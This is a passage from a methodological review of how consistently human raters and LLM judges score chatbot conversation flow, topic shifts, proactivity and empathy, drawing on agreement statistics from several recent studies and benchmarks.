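| Irrelevant | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Factually wrong | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.84 |

The annotators agreed well on factual errors, which they could look up, so they were evidently careful. Yet their alphas are low for all three faults of flow, even though these sound easy to check. The French alphas are low partly because annotators rarely reported faults. They gave the same answer about repetition for 97% of the French conversations.

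Mendonça and colleagues asked about unnecessary repetition that adds no value, so annotators had to find repetition and decide whether it served a purpose. In one German conversation, an amateur astronomer comes home from a long night of observing and wants a shower. The chatbot tells him several times that he has earned his shower and his sleep. The annotator marked this as repetitive, but another reader might have found it friendly. In interviews after the study, annotators attributed their few disagreements to personal opinion.

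The rating format may also have lowered agreement. A rater who overlooks one contradiction reverses their answer for the whole conversation, but would get only one of many ratings wrong if they judged each message. The ABC-Eval raters, who marked single messages, agreed more on repetition, though the chatbots they rated also made cruder mistakes.

Another difference is that the simulated users were cooperative. Mendonça and colleagues note that an LLM playing the user rarely complains about the chatbot. A real person might write "you already told me that", and every rater would notice the repetition.

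### Scoring changes of topic

To rate a change of topic, a rater has to notice it, work out who introduced it, and judge whether it made sense at that moment. Raters can disagree at each step, but studies usually report only one score.

In *DocTalk*, Lee, Bonab and colleagues (2025) scored topic changes as a proportion. They built a large collection of artificial conversations for training LLMs. Their software picked up to three related Wikipedia articles, turned each paragraph into a chatbot message, and used a scoring model to put the paragraphs into a plausible order. An LLM then wrote a user question to go before each paragraph. One conversation begins with Toronto General Hospital, moves to the University of Toronto's medical degree and the medical school's world ranking, then returns to the hospital and its transplants.

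Five annotators, all native English speakers, read 50 of the conversations and counted the illogical topic shifts in each. The score was the proportion of shifts that were logical. It averaged 0.83, and alpha was 0.88.

This score is easy to understand, but it should be reported with the number of topic changes. A chatbot that changes the subject once, appropriately, scores 1.00, while one that changes it ten times, eight of them appropriately, scores 0.80, even though users may much prefer talking to it. A chatbot that never changes the subject has no score.

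Raters who agree on the proportion may also disagree about which shifts were illogical. The conversations moved between articles about 23 times on average, so a score of 0.83 means roughly four illogical shifts. Two annotators could object to entirely different sets of four shifts and still give the conversation the same score.

Another problem is deciding who changed the subject. In these conversations, the software chose each paragraph first and the LLM then wrote a user question to fit before it, so the user always seems to change the subject. In a live chat, a rater would mainly want to judge the chatbot's changes, and would have to separate them from the user's.

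Yoon, Son and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Task-Oriented and Chitchat Dialogues*, used pairwise comparison instead. They trained a model to move between small talk and practical tasks. For example, if a user booking a ticket starts talking about past trips, the chatbot should respond to the story and then return to the booking. Ten evaluators, a mix of language-technology specialists and ordinary users, compared the model's replies with GPT-4o's in 77 conversations. They picked the better reply on each of four qualities, including transition naturalness, or how smoothly and logically the conversation shifts between small talk and the task.

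The trained model won about 70% of the comparisons overall and was ahead on all four qualities. If 54 of 77 evaluations favoured it, sampling error alone would put the true rate between about 60% and 80%. Yoon and colleagues report win rates for the human evaluation but no measure of how much the evaluators agreed, so readers can't tell whether people share an idea of what a natural transition is.

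The evaluators also could not call a tie. When two replies handle a transition equally well, or neither contains one, an evaluator who must choose will probably pick the reply that seems better in general. An LLM judge that could declare ties preferred the trained model's transitions only 33.7% of the time. The definition of a transition also covers only shifts between small talk and tasks, so a clumsy jump from films to a death in the family would not count.

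Yoon and colleagues also measured transitions without using human ratings. They counted a switch as attempted when the chatbot moved from one mode to the other, and as successful when the user's next message went along with it. GPT-4o, with a few examples in its instructions, attempted 1.58 switches per conversation, of which 0.87 succeeded. The best trained model attempted 1.34, of which 1.32 succeeded. GPT-4o often changed mode at the wrong moment, which these counts would have shown even if every evaluator had found its wording pleasant.

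Yoon and colleagues also counted how often the chatbot returned to a mode it had left, such as going back to a task after small talk. Only about a third of the successful returns resumed the same request, and the rest began a new one, so a chatbot could do well on this count while forgetting an unfinished booking. Users may also follow a change of subject just to be polite, so neither the counts nor the win rates show whether people welcome a chatbot's proactivity.

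A study that needs more detail on topic changes could split the rating into two steps. Some raters would mark where the subject changed and who changed it, much as the ABC-Eval raters labelled messages that switched topic. Others would read each marked change, along with everything before it, and judge whether it made sense. Researchers could then report agreement on each step to show whether raters had missed the changes or disagreed about their quality.

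### When agreement looks too good

Lee and colleagues report an alpha of 0.88 for topic shifts and 0.80 for whether a conversation felt natural, even though naturalness is a matter of taste. The 0.88 is far above anything that Joko, Jeong and colleagues or Mendonça and colleagues found for judgments about managing a conversation. Whether these figures show that people can agree this well about flow depends on how the rating was done.

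The average conversation in the collection had 82 exchanges, each with a question of about 27 words and an answer of about 87, or roughly 9,400 words in total. Fifty conversations of that length would come to about 470,000 words. The annotators did all their rating in two 90-minute sessions, so they would have had to read about 2,600 words a minute, without pausing to count anything. They also had to rate 50 conversations from a different collection in the same sessions. Unless the sampled conversations were much shorter than average, the annotators must have skimmed. People who skim can still agree if they rely on the same cues, such as the article titles, which the annotators used for a question about how closely the topics were related.

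Kotalawala, Dilranga and colleagues (2026) also report very high agreement in *CONVODRIFT*, with an average alpha of 0.88. Three annotators rated 175 of the same conversations on seven five-point scales, covering conversation quality and whether the tone-change labels were correct.

These conversations are requests to write and rewrite a short text, such as an email or a tweet. Each has six requests and six responses, all generated by LLMs. In one, the user asks for a tweet about recovery as a continuing part of resilience, then for a more formal version, a shorter one, a more casual one, one with a nature metaphor, and one in two sentences. An annotator can compare two versions to see whether the new one is shorter and still makes the same point. The researchers deliberately kept the meaning fixed and used software to remove conversations without the required structure.

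Kotalawala and colleagues have good evidence that people can agree on whether a model followed a series of editing instructions. Their alpha doesn't carry over to live chats, where the user and the chatbot choose the subject as they go and there is no fixed text to compare with. For example, a user might unexpectedly mention a sick father between two questions about recipes, and there is no rule for how long the chatbot should talk about the father before returning to the recipes.

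### What an excerpt hides

Even careful raters can score flow too low or too high if they see only part of a conversation. Suppose an excerpt opens with the chatbot asking how an interview went. A rater may mark this down as an abrupt change of subject when the chatbot has in fact remembered something the user mentioned that morning. In another excerpt, the chatbot asks whether the user has any brothers or sisters. A rater may credit it with polite interest, unaware that the user spent ten minutes describing her sister an hour earlier.

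Raters can only notice a contradiction or repetition if both messages are in the excerpt, so errors in rating these mostly favour the chatbot. Wei and colleagues used excerpts of 20 consecutive messages. If such a window moves through a chat one message at a time, most messages appear in 20 different excerpts. When a chatbot contradicts something it said 15 messages earlier, only five of the 20 excerpts that contain the contradiction also contain the original statement, so a rater who gets one of the 20 at random has a one in four chance of being able to notice. If the two messages are 20 or more apart, no excerpt contains both, and adding raters won't help.

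Showing raters the whole conversation solves this only if they read it. Joko lists skipping the context as a known problem with crowdworkers, which is why the crowdworkers in that study had to score every reply in order before scoring the conversation. For a long chat, researchers could instead give raters the excerpt and a short list of what the user had already said about the people and plans in it. The list would have to be written by someone who didn't know how the chatbot did, because otherwise it might steer the raters.

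Transcripts also often omit the time between messages. If a user writes "anyway, what should I cook tonight?" ten seconds after describing an argument at work, the chatbot should perhaps ask whether the user is all right before suggesting a recipe. If the same message comes eight hours later, going back to the argument could be intrusive. Timestamps are easy to include, and raters need them to judge whether a chatbot returned to a subject too soon or too late.

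Raters may also wrongly blame the chatbot for a change of subject. A user who answers "ok" three times in a row has arguably finished with the topic, and a chatbot that moves on is following the user's lead. Raters who see only an excerpt that begins after the third "ok" may think the chatbot dropped the subject for no reason.

### Pauses, overlaps and interruptions

In spoken conversation, flow also depends on when people talk. A half-second pause before "yes" can sound like ordinary thinking, and a three-second one like doubt or a bad connection. Listeners say "mm-hm" while the other person is talking, which linguists call a backchannel. People also interrupt, sometimes rudely and sometimes because they are keen to help. A transcript puts all of this in sequence, so if a user's line stops halfway and the assistant's line follows, the reader can't tell whether the user trailed off or the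 assistant cut in.

Many voice assistants wait for the user to finish before they speak. Full-duplex models can listen and talk at the same time, so they can backchannel and interrupt. Züfle, Klejch and colleagues (2026), in *F-Actor*, trained such a model to follow written instructions about how it talks, including exactly how many times to interrupt and backchannel. They argue that users should be able to set these behaviours because the best ones vary widely between people and situations. If so, an average rating of "smooth flow" in speech may match few people's preferences.

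To test the model, Züfle and colleagues had two copies of it talk to each other. The researchers compared the number of interruptions and backchannels they had requested with the number that software detected in the recordings. Short backchannels and overlapping speech are easy to miss or match to the wrong words in a transcript, and the first tool they tried often mislabelled interruptions and backchannels at its default settings. They compared timestamps from three tools and searched for the settings that worked best on their data. Software needs a cut-off for when an overlap counts as an interruption, so two studies with different cut-offs could report different interruption rates for the same recording.

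These counts measure whether the model followed instructions, but not whether an interruption annoyed anyone, since no person took part in the conversation. The training data was also synthetic, about 2,000 hours of speech, because there are no large sets of real two-way recordings with labelled backchannels and interruptions.

People also judge spoken replies differently when they only read them. Jeong and colleagues evaluated assistants meant to speak to drivers, but they used text, which left out speech-recognition errors, the sound of the voice and delays. Annotators rated whether each reply was brief and clear enough for speech on a scale from 1 to 3, and their agreement was lower than on any other question (alpha = 0.27). A sentence that looks short on a screen can feel long to someone driving through a busy junction, and the annotators may have imagined different driving conditions.

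Raters of voice assistants should hear the recording, preferably with the user and the assistant on separate tracks so that overlaps are clear. They can reliably mark where both spoke at once only if they are told how to treat an "mm-hm". The user should judge whether an overlap was welcome. Researchers could play the recording back to users soon after the conversation and ask them to mark where they felt rushed, interrupted or left waiting.

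### What raters judge reliably about flow

In text chats, raters are most reliable when judging whether a single reply fits what the user has just said. Joko's alpha for relevance was 0.61, so the Spearman-Brown formula predicts that averaging three workers' ratings would reach a reliability of 0.80. The question of whether the user would want to carry on would need seven workers to reach that level, and Jeong and colleagues' question about brevity would need eleven. As chatbots improve and irrelevant replies become rare, rating relevance will also take more workers.

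Raters can identify repetition and contradiction if they have the full conversation and mark individual messages, but the low alphas from whole-conversation labels show that researchers can't assume raters will agree. Researchers should ask raters whether the chatbot repeated itself and, in a separate question, whether the repetition was annoying.

The evidence is weakest for ratings of whether a change of subject felt natural. Yoon and colleagues give no agreement figure. Lee and colleagues report high agreement, but on encyclopedia paragraphs that the annotators could hardly have read in full. Anyone who publishes a score for natural topic changes in live chats should measure rater agreement on that question in those chats. Judging pace from an untimed transcript is a bigger problem, because even raters who agree can't know whether the user felt hurried.

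## Rating proactivity

Changing the subject is only one way for a chatbot to take the initiative. Suppose a user writes, "I'm flying out on Friday with a bottle of wine for my sister's wedding. How heavy can my cabin bag be?" After giving the weight limit, the chatbot could add something unprompted in at least four ways:

| Kind of initiative | What the chatbot might add |
|---|---|
| Asking a question | "Are you looking forward to the wedding?" |
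| Voicing an opinion or interest | "I think wine is a lovely present." |
| Changing the topic | "Did you ever finish that book you were reading?" |
| Acting on a need the user implied | "Most airports won't let the wine through security, so you'll have to check it in." |

Studies count different rows of this table as proactivity. Wei and colleagues' statement on proactivity covered feelings, opinions and curiosity. Finch and Choi's definition covers only moving between topics, and the ABC-Eval labels covered follow-ups and topic switches. A chatbot could chat about the wedding, bring up the book and do well on all of these measures without mentioning the problem with the wine. Raters asked only whether a chatbot "took the initiative" have to decide which rows count, and they may decide differently.

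### Why counting questions is a poor measure

Questions are the easiest kind of initiative to count, since software can look for question marks. But a chatbot told to be proactive may simply ask more questions, and some questions don't show initiative; a chatbot booking a flight, for example, has to ask for the date.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Proactive Information Probing*, studied customer-service chatbots that try to learn something the company wants to know while they answer the customer. In one example, a customer asks about iron ore prices, and the chatbot asks in return whether the customer has been following inventory levels. They compared three ways of getting GPT-4o Mini to do this in conversations with customers simulated by LLMs. One version had instructions to plan its next step towards the information. Another received suggestions from an LLM before each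 reply. The third was their own system, in which a small model had learned when to ask and when to wait.

| Chatbot | Got the information | Questions customers rejected or ignored | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told to be proactive | 86% | 50% | 3.1 |
| Given suggestions | 64% | 65% | 4.1 |
| Trained when to ask | 87% | 25% | 1.9 |

Each chat ended when the chatbot had the information or after eight turns. The trained system was the most successful and met the least resistance, so it probably asked the fewest questions. It would probably have ranked last for proactivity if the measure had been the number of questions asked.

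The rejection rates are weak evidence of how real customers would respond. Each simulated customer's reasons to refuse came from a list of eight, such as an interruption or an off-topic question, and the small model had practised on customers with reasons from the same list. The customer gains nothing from being asked about inventory levels, but a rater might read the question as friendly interest and give the chatbot credit for it.

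Researchers who count a chatbot's questions should at least leave out those it needs to ask to complete the task, and record whether the user answered the rest. This measure is still imperfect, because people often answer out of politeness.

### ProactBench: deciding in advance what counts

Acting on an implied need is harder to score, because raters first have to agree that the user implied one. Harfi, Salimi and colleagues (2026) tried to solve this in *ProactBench* by deciding what would count before the chatbot replied. *ProactBench* gives no credit for following instructions, asking about something the user has already explained, or making a general offer of further help.

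LLMs wrote all the conversations. An LLM called the Planner was given a profile of an invented American user and a goal that the user doesn't reveal. It chose which details the user would mention, with at most one main detail per message. A second LLM turned the plan into messages in one of 24 styles, some terse and some chatty. The chatbot received only the conversation. At certain points, which Harfi and colleagues call triggers, the Planner marked the next reply for scoring and wrote a rubric describing a Pass, a Partial and a Fail. Sixteen models then wrote their own replies at the same triggers, and another LLM, GPT-5.4, graded them against the rubrics.

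In one conversation, the user asks what normally goes into a review package for a street design that is 60% complete, and mentions that some drainage and clash notes are unfinished because the coordinator is away this week. The unstated need comes from the coordinator's absence, which leaves nobody clearly responsible for the missing pieces and could delay the schedule. Qwen3.5-397B suggested marking the drawings as preliminary, keeping a log of known issues and warning the client that the next deadline might move, and got a Pass. GPT-5.5 also suggested a log, but mostly returned the checklist the user had asked for, so it got a Partial. A reply with only the checklist would fail.

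The benchmark has 624 triggers of three types:

- **Emergent** triggers come early in the conversation and require the chatbot to infer a need from one detail, such as the absent coordinator.
- **Critical** triggers come in the middle and require it to combine details. One user is planning a two-night road trip and later mentions ripe tomatoes that need using up. To pass, the chatbot has to notice that the tomatoes won't last until the user gets home.
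- **Recovery** triggers come after the user has said the task is finished. The chatbot has to add something useful that draws on an earlier detail.

The models did much worse on Recovery than on Emergent or Critical triggers. The highest pass rates were 72.9% on Emergent and 75.4% on Critical, but only 37.2% on Recovery, achieved by GPT-5.5. Fourteen of the 16 models passed fewer than 20% on Recovery. When Harfi and colleagues had an LLM sort the Recovery failures of eight models, 44% were pleasant but empty goodbyes and 45% repeated work the chatbot had already delivered.

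The 37.2% figure depends on which LLM scores the replies. GPT-5.4 wrote the rubrics and scored the replies, and it comes from the same company as GPT-5.5. Harfi and colleagues had two other LLMs rescore the replies of seven models in 50 conversations, counting a Partial as half a Pass. GPT-5.5's Recovery score was 52.9% under GPT-5.4, 35.7% under Claude Opus 4.7 and 33.7% under Kimi K2.6. GPT-5.5 came first under all three judges, but its lead fell from 25.5 percentage points under GPT-5.4 to 8.2 under Claude and 5.0 under Kimi.

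### People applying the same rubric

Harfi and colleagues then asked people to rate replies as the judge had. They chose 60 triggers, 20 of each type, and recruited crowdworkers with English as their first language, a degree and some experience of labelling data for AI. For each reply, raters saw the conversation, a list of the details the user had disclosed, and the rubric. They didn't see the judge's score or which model had written the reply. The analysis covers 258 ratings from 17 raters, two of whom contributed only three ratings between them.

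| Trigger type | Alpha among raters | Weighted kappa, raters' majority vote and LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| Emergent | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Critical | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| Recovery | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| All | 0.69 | 0.59 |

An alpha of 0.69 is high for proactivity. Crowdworkers who scored whole ABC-Eval conversations for proactivity reached 0.24. Much of the improvement probably comes from telling raters exactly what to look for in a single reply. An LLM had already decided what the user needed, so the raters were agreeing only on whether the reply met that need. The study didn't test whether they would have spotted the need themselves or thought it worth raising.

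The choice of replies may also have raised alpha. Harfi and colleagues selected nearly equal numbers of replies that the judge had passed, partly passed and failed, which gives a wider spread of quality than a random sample would have.

The kappa of 0.59 (95% confidence interval 0.34 to 0.79) measures agreement between the judge and the raters' majority vote on the 45 replies that had at least three ratings. The two matched exactly on 29 replies and were two steps apart on only three. The judge passed 18 replies and the raters passed 25, a difference that could be due to chance.

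Harfi and colleagues also removed one rater, along with 17 ratings, for agreeing too little with the judge. Before collecting data, they had decided to exclude anyone whose weighted kappa with the judge was below 0.10 over at least five ratings. Such a rater may have been careless, but a careful rater with a different idea of helpful initiative would also be excluded, and the study was meant to find out whether such people exist. Even if every rater answered at random, keeping only those who happened to match the judge would make the remaining raters appear to support it.

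The effect here was small because only one rater failed the check. Agreement between individual ratings and the judge was 0.48 with that person included and 0.50 without. Harfi and colleagues give no such comparison for the 0.69 or the 0.59. It would be safer to use a check that doesn't involve the judge, such as planting a few replies with an obvious answer or setting a minimum reading time.

### One welcome suggestion is not a welcome habit

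People may agree that a reply shows initiative and still not want it. Harfi and colleagues tested this with pairs of replies to Recovery triggers. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote both replies in each pair, one of them with the rubric in its instructions. Eight raters compared the replies without knowing which was which. They preferred the rubric-guided one in 80% of 144 comparisons, excluding ties (confidence interval 74% to 86%). They chose it 70% of the time even when the reply written without the rubric had already passed.

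One rater chose the rubric-guided reply only 20% of the time and spent a median of 20 seconds per pair. Harfi and colleagues kept this rater in the main result. Excluding the rater under a preset time limit would have raised that result to 89.5%.

The preference is clear, but the wording of the question contributed to it. Raters could say only that one reply was "more helpful and proactive" or that the two were about the same. A rater who found one reply more proactive and the other more pleasant had no suitable answer, and the wording implied that proactivity was good. The rubric-guided replies were probably also longer, and in Smith and colleagues' study, raters comparing replies side by side tended to favour longer ones.

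A bigger limitation of this result is that each comparison concerned a single moment, not a long conversation. The Planner had chosen that moment because a suggestion would fit, but a user would get suggestions day after day. If a chatbot adds advice to ten messages and each piece independently has an 80% chance of being welcome, the chance that the user welcomes all ten is 0.8^10, or about 11%. An unwelcome suggestion can also make the next one more irritating.

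The benchmark also never tests whether a chatbot can hold back. It scores only replies where initiative is supposed to help, so a chatbot that added advice to all its other replies would lose no points. In one Recovery conversation, a user with an art installation to set up says that the paperwork is final and that the car will be loaded after work. GPT-5.5 passed by listing eleven things to check and advising the user to pack that night. Qwen3.5-397B praised the plan, wished the user luck and failed. The checklist might save the user from forgetting an extension cord, but it might also annoy someone who has just said they are finished. Harfi and colleagues agree that models should learn when initiative is welcome rather than maximize it, and they suggest teaching this with preferences from real users' sessions.

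### Six raters, one score

Huang and colleagues also had people rate their customer-service chatbots. Six raters together read ten conversations between a chatbot and a simulated customer, discussed how naturally the chatbot's questions fitted the conversation, and agreed on one score from 1 to 5. The stated aim was to reduce individual subjectivity, but it also means readers can't see whether the raters disagreed.

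Discussion can correct a misreading, such as a missed message, but it can hide disagreement. Suppose three raters would have given a 5, and three would have given a 2 because they dislike a company fishing for information. After talking, the group might settle on a 4, the same score six people would give if they all thought the questions were fairly good. A confident speaker can also sway the others. With one score per conversation, nobody can calculate how much the raters agreed, and six people provide only one set of scores.

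Huang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.73 and an alpha of 0.69, but both measure agreement between the human scores and an LLM judge's. If discussion led the raters to an unusual view, these figures wouldn't show that other people disagreed. Huang and colleagues could have avoided this problem by having each rater write down a score before the discussion and publishing those scores too.

Their "overall user satisfaction" has a different weakness, because nobody asked users whether they were satisfied. It is a formula that gives equal weight to the score for natural questions and the share of questions that customers didn't reject:

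satisfaction = (naturalness score + 5 × (1 − share of questions rejected)) / 2

A score of 4.8 with no rejected questions gives 4.9 out of 5. A customer who politely answered every question but never used the service again would therefore appear highly satisfied. In another test, six people played customers and chose whether to answer. Huang and colleagues' system also performed best there, but the six came from the same pool that had rated the conversations.

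A single score can also hide one rater's differing judgements. In *ProactiveEval* (Liu, Wan and colleagues, 2025), an LLM gave each conversation one score from 1 to 10 for how well the chatbot guided a simulated user towards a target. The score combines step-by-step guidance, personal relevance, tone, clarity and naturalness. Of the 28 model set-ups tested, 25 averaged between 8 and 9.01, so most of the differences were small. The researchers scored a sample of 50 targets and conversations, and their weighted kappa with the LLM was 0.72 for guidance. They do not report how well human raters agreed with each other.

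The conversations in *ProactiveEval* include persuasion, where the chatbot tries to change what the user thinks or does. A chatbot scores well if it steers the user skilfully towards a preset target, whether or not the user wanted to get there. Some pushiness does lower the score. Several reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, put many of their goals into the opening message and scored lower than the same models did without reasoning first.

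### Asking the people who received it

The person a chatbot interrupts is the best judge of whether its initiative was intrusive. In *Proactive Conversational Agents with Inner Thoughts* (2025), twelve people chatted in pairs on Slack, a workplace messaging service, with an AI as the third member. Each pair spent ten minutes with each of three versions of the AI. One talked constantly, one joined in when it had something relevant to add, and one spoke only when it had a strong reason to.

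Six of the twelve participants liked the middle version best, four preferred the most talkative version and two the quiet one. Seven disliked the quiet one most. One person said the most talkative version's long, unnecessary questions broke the rhythm of the chat, while another compared it to friends who are excited to talk. On the Likert scales, the versions differed significantly only in how extroverted and socially present they seemed. Ratings of initiative did not differ significantly, even though initiative was what the researchers had varied. Twelve people are too few to detect small differences, but asking them for a favourite and a reason revealed more than the scales did.

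Observers in the same project rated whether AIs "are able to take the initiative" in simulated group chats. Because the question is about ability, an observer who would soon have left the chat could still give a high score.

In *When Should AI Chime In?*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked about timing in much more detail. Their 89 participants held 35 typed group conversations about research or about planning a trip or event. Afterwards, they wrote factual messages that an AI could usefully have contributed. Each member of the group then marked the best point for the message, marked the stretch in which it would have been acceptable, or indicated that it shouldn't appear at all.

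Everyone in the group chose the same best point for only 30% of the 384 messages, but for 77% there was at least one point that everyone found acceptable. Participants then saw each other's choices and could change their own, but they didn't have to agree. They kept their original best point in 85% of the choices they revisited. Huang and colleagues' method would have combined most of those differences into one score, even though participants had seen the alternatives and weren't persuaded.

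People who hadn't been in the conversation struggled to time the contribution when reading one message at a time. They chose a point within at least one participant's acceptable stretch 54% of the time, compared with 26% for a random choice, and were too early in 40% of cases. The AI models were too early in 46%. Their written reasoning nearly always cited the message's relevance as the reason to speak and hardly ever addressed whether to wait. When given the whole transcript, the same models chose an acceptable point 93% of the time. Observers who rate a finished transcript also have hindsight, so they may overlook how premature a remark seemed at the time.

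Participants had hindsight too, because they marked the timing after the chat. They rejected a message outright in only 4% of judgements, but people had written these messages to be useful. The rejection rate for an AI's own ideas could be much higher.

In *ProAgent* (2025), 20 people judged whether an assistant was intrusive when it used sensor data to offer help unprompted, such as bus arrival times or a lower price for something they were looking at. Fifteen said it wasn't and five were neutral. Several found the rival systems more intrusive because they spoke up too often or at irrelevant moments. The rivals also tended to ask whether the user needed help instead of giving it, which is another reason not to reward a chatbot for each question it asks.

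Harari and Amir (2025), in *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, found no evidence that asking first makes initiative more polite, as designers often assume. In their second experiment, 571 American workers imagined preparing a presentation with an AI tool that helped when asked, offered help unprompted, or delivered an unrequested draft. Participants rated how much the help made them doubt their competence. Compared with requested help, the offer increased this doubt by about a third of a standard deviation, and the draft increased it by slightly less. The difference between the offer and the draft wasn't significant. Participants were also less willing to accept unrequested help.

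Participants were reacting to an imagined message about a task on which colleagues would judge them. Unrequested help with a bus timetable probably wouldn't hurt anyone's pride. In *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* (2026), an AI started a conversation about what people were seeing in their content feed, and users rated the acceptability of its initiative 5.61 out of 7. It waited until they had scrolled past about 20 items and changed nothing without their consent. In an earlier design study, two participants had compared a more proactive version to someone looking over their shoulder.

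### Whose idea of intrusive?

Expectations about advice differ between people, and probably between cultures. Harari and Amir cite a 2020 survey in which personality and social background affected how much proactivity people expected from AI systems. The main studies don't compare countries. Harfi and colleagues used invented American users and raters from the United States, Britain and Canada, and they warn that norms about unsolicited advice vary with language and culture. Harari and Amir tested only workers in the United States and say that cultural differences in seeking help could change their results.

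A fair test would have people in several countries talk with the same chatbot in their own languages and mark each unprompted remark as welcome or unwelcome soon after receiving it. Translation needs care, since a word for "proactive" may sound like praise in one language and like meddling in another. Researchers would also have to compare differences between countries with differences within them. Twelve people from one institution split six, four and two over how talkative an AI should be, so with only a handful of participants per country, ordinary differences in taste could easily look cultural.

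## Rating emotional awareness

Raters can reasonably score the same reply high on initiative and low on emotional awareness. Suppose a user writes, "I've barely slept since the redundancy letter came," and the chatbot answers with tips for falling asleep. Raters looking for proactivity might give it credit for acting on a need the user only implied. Raters using Lend an Ear, a questionnaire about supportive conversations, would mark it down, because one of the six questions treats unsolicited advice as a fault.

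A single question about empathy can hide similar conflicts. The chatbot might have replied, "That must be heartbreaking. I'm so sorry, and I'm here for you. Have you tried going to bed earlier?" If the user is mainly furious with the employer, the chatbot has expressed warmth but named the wrong emotion. The bedtime tip doesn't fit the problem, yet the user may feel understood because a kind word was all they wanted. A rater with one scale for "empathy" has to combine all of this into one number, and two careful raters can weigh the parts differently.

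The four parts also need different evidence. Users can say what they felt, so their reports can be used to check whether the chatbot named the right emotion. Observers can judge warmth from the wording. They can only partly judge whether a reply fits, because that depends on the situation and on what the user wanted from the conversation. Only the user knows whether they felt understood.

### Two hundred conversations and 21 questions

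*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, February 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on how far raters agree about such questions. A team led from Northwestern University scored 200 text conversations in which one side describes a personal problem and the other offers support. They drew 50 conversations from each of four collections and used each collection's own questionnaire.

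| Questionnaire | What raters read | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Empathetic Dialogues | Short chats in which one crowdworker describes a situation that made them feel, for example, sad or ashamed | 3, scored 1 to 5 |
| EPITOME | A post from a Reddit mental health forum and one reply | 3, scored 0 to 2 |
| Perceived Empathy | A personal situation and one stranger's written reply | 9, scored 1 to 7 |
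| Lend an Ear | Four-minute live chats about trouble at work | 6, scored 1 to 5 |

People, not chatbots, wrote every supportive message that the study rated. In the 50 Lend an Ear chats, an LLM played the person in trouble, but the raters scored only the human supporter. The results therefore show how well people and LLMs judge empathy in messages written by people. Agreement between raters might differ for the longer, more polished replies that chatbots write.

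Three of the paper's co-authors were the experts: two senior communication professors and a junior scholar who had trained with one of them. Each gave 1,050 scores. For three of the questionnaires, the researchers reused crowdworkers' ratings from earlier studies, and for Lend an Ear they recruited 150 new raters. Three LLMs, all since superseded, answered the same questions, and the main results use one of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro.

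The figures below are quadratically weighted kappas. The experts' column gives the lowest and highest kappas among the three pairs of experts. The other two columns give agreement with the median of the three experts' scores.

| Question | Questionnaire | Experts with each other | Crowd with experts | Gemini with experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practical advice | Perceived Empathy | 0.69–0.81 | 0.34 | 0.74 |
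| Explorations (tries to learn more about the person's experience) | EPITOME | 0.74–0.84 | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| Shifting the focus to oneself | Lend an Ear | 0.52–0.82 | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| Encouraging elaboration | Lend an Ear | 0.62–0.73 | 0.43 | 0.86 |
| Unsolicited advice | Lend an Ear | 0.54–0.70 | 0.33 | 0.66 |
| Effort put into the reply | Perceived Empathy | 0.64–0.78 | 0.34 | 0.70 |
| Emotional support | Perceived Empathy | 0.59–0.74 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
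| Would feel understood, validated, affirmed, accepted, cared for, seen (six questions) | Perceived Empathy | 0.39–0.69 | 0.14–0.20 | 0.45–0.63 |
| Understanding of feelings | Empathetic Dialogues | 0.51–0.62 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Emotional reactions (warmth, compassion, concern) | EPITOME | 0.35–0.56 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Relevance | Empathetic Dialogues | 0.44–0.58 | 0.56 | 0.23 |
| Dismissing emotions | Lend an Ear | 0.35–0.51 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
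| Demonstrating understanding | Lend an Ear | 0.37–0.47 | 0.14 | 0.59 |
| Validating emotions | Lend an Ear | 0.25–0.58 | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| Interpretations (communicates understanding) | EPITOME | 0.26–0.62 | 0.37 | 0.59 |
| Fluency | Empathetic Dialogues | 0.11–0.41 | 0.35 | 0.27 |

None of the 21 questions is about whether the supporter identified the right emotion. The closest ones are about whether the reply showed an understanding of the person's feelings, which a vague reply can do without naming any. In six of the Perceived Empathy questions, raters predict how the reply would make somebody else feel.

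### Why the experts agreed on some questions and not others

The experts agreed most about acts visible in the text, such as the supporter asking a question or recommending a course of action. Agreement was lower when they had to infer from the wording whether the supporter had understood the person.

One of the paper's examples, from the Reddit collection, shows both kinds of judgment. The reply includes the line "Anyone in your life you could reach out to?" All three experts counted this as an exploration because the writer asks about the person's life, and all three called it weak because it is superficial and sends the person back to their own friends for support. They could have disagreed about its strength while still agreeing that it was an exploration.

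Deciding whether the reply communicates understanding is harder. The experts scored the reply as weak understanding, citing "Being alone is difficult", which paraphrases the person's situation. One rater may take that sentence as a sign that the writer grasped the person's loneliness, and another as a platitude that anybody could write after reading the first line of the post. The crowdworker scored the same reply as strong understanding and cited "I reconnected with an old friend", which is about the writer. The experts agreed on this reply, but across all 50 conversations their kappas for this question were as low as 0.26.

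Some of the disagreement seems to have come from Expert 1. On Interpretations, Experts 2 and 3 agreed at 0.62, but Expert 1 agreed with them at only 0.26 and 0.29. On validating emotions, Experts 2 and 3 agreed at 0.58, while the pairs that included Expert 1 agreed at 0.25 and 0.39. Expert 1 may have understood these two questions differently, and discussing the definitions might have closed much of the gap. Some of the gap could also be chance, since there were only 50 conversations per question.

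The researchers regard their figures as a lower bound on what experts can achieve, because the three scored without the rounds of joint practice usual in communication research. They cite work with another coding scheme, in which trained annotators reached an alpha of 0.73 on 15-minute conversations.

### Nine questions with nearly one answer

Splitting a broad question into narrower ones helps only if raters can tell the parts apart. To test this, the researchers calculated a variance inflation factor for each question, which measures how well the scores on one question can be predicted from the scores on the others in the same questionnaire:

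variance inflation factor = 1 / (1 − R²)

R² is the share of the variation in one question's scores that the other questions account for. A variance inflation factor of 1 means the question is unrelated to the others, and a factor of 10 means they account for 90% of its variation. In the experts' ratings, the factor was above 10 for eight of the nine Perceived Empathy questions and all three Empathetic Dialogues questions.

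Once an expert had rated how understood a reply would make someone feel, the scores for validated, affirmed, accepted, cared for and seen added almost no information. If a study reports that people rated its chatbot higher than a rival on all nine questions, the result is closer to one finding than to nine that confirm each other. Researchers should average the overlapping questions into one score, or ask just one of them and use the saved time for more conversations.

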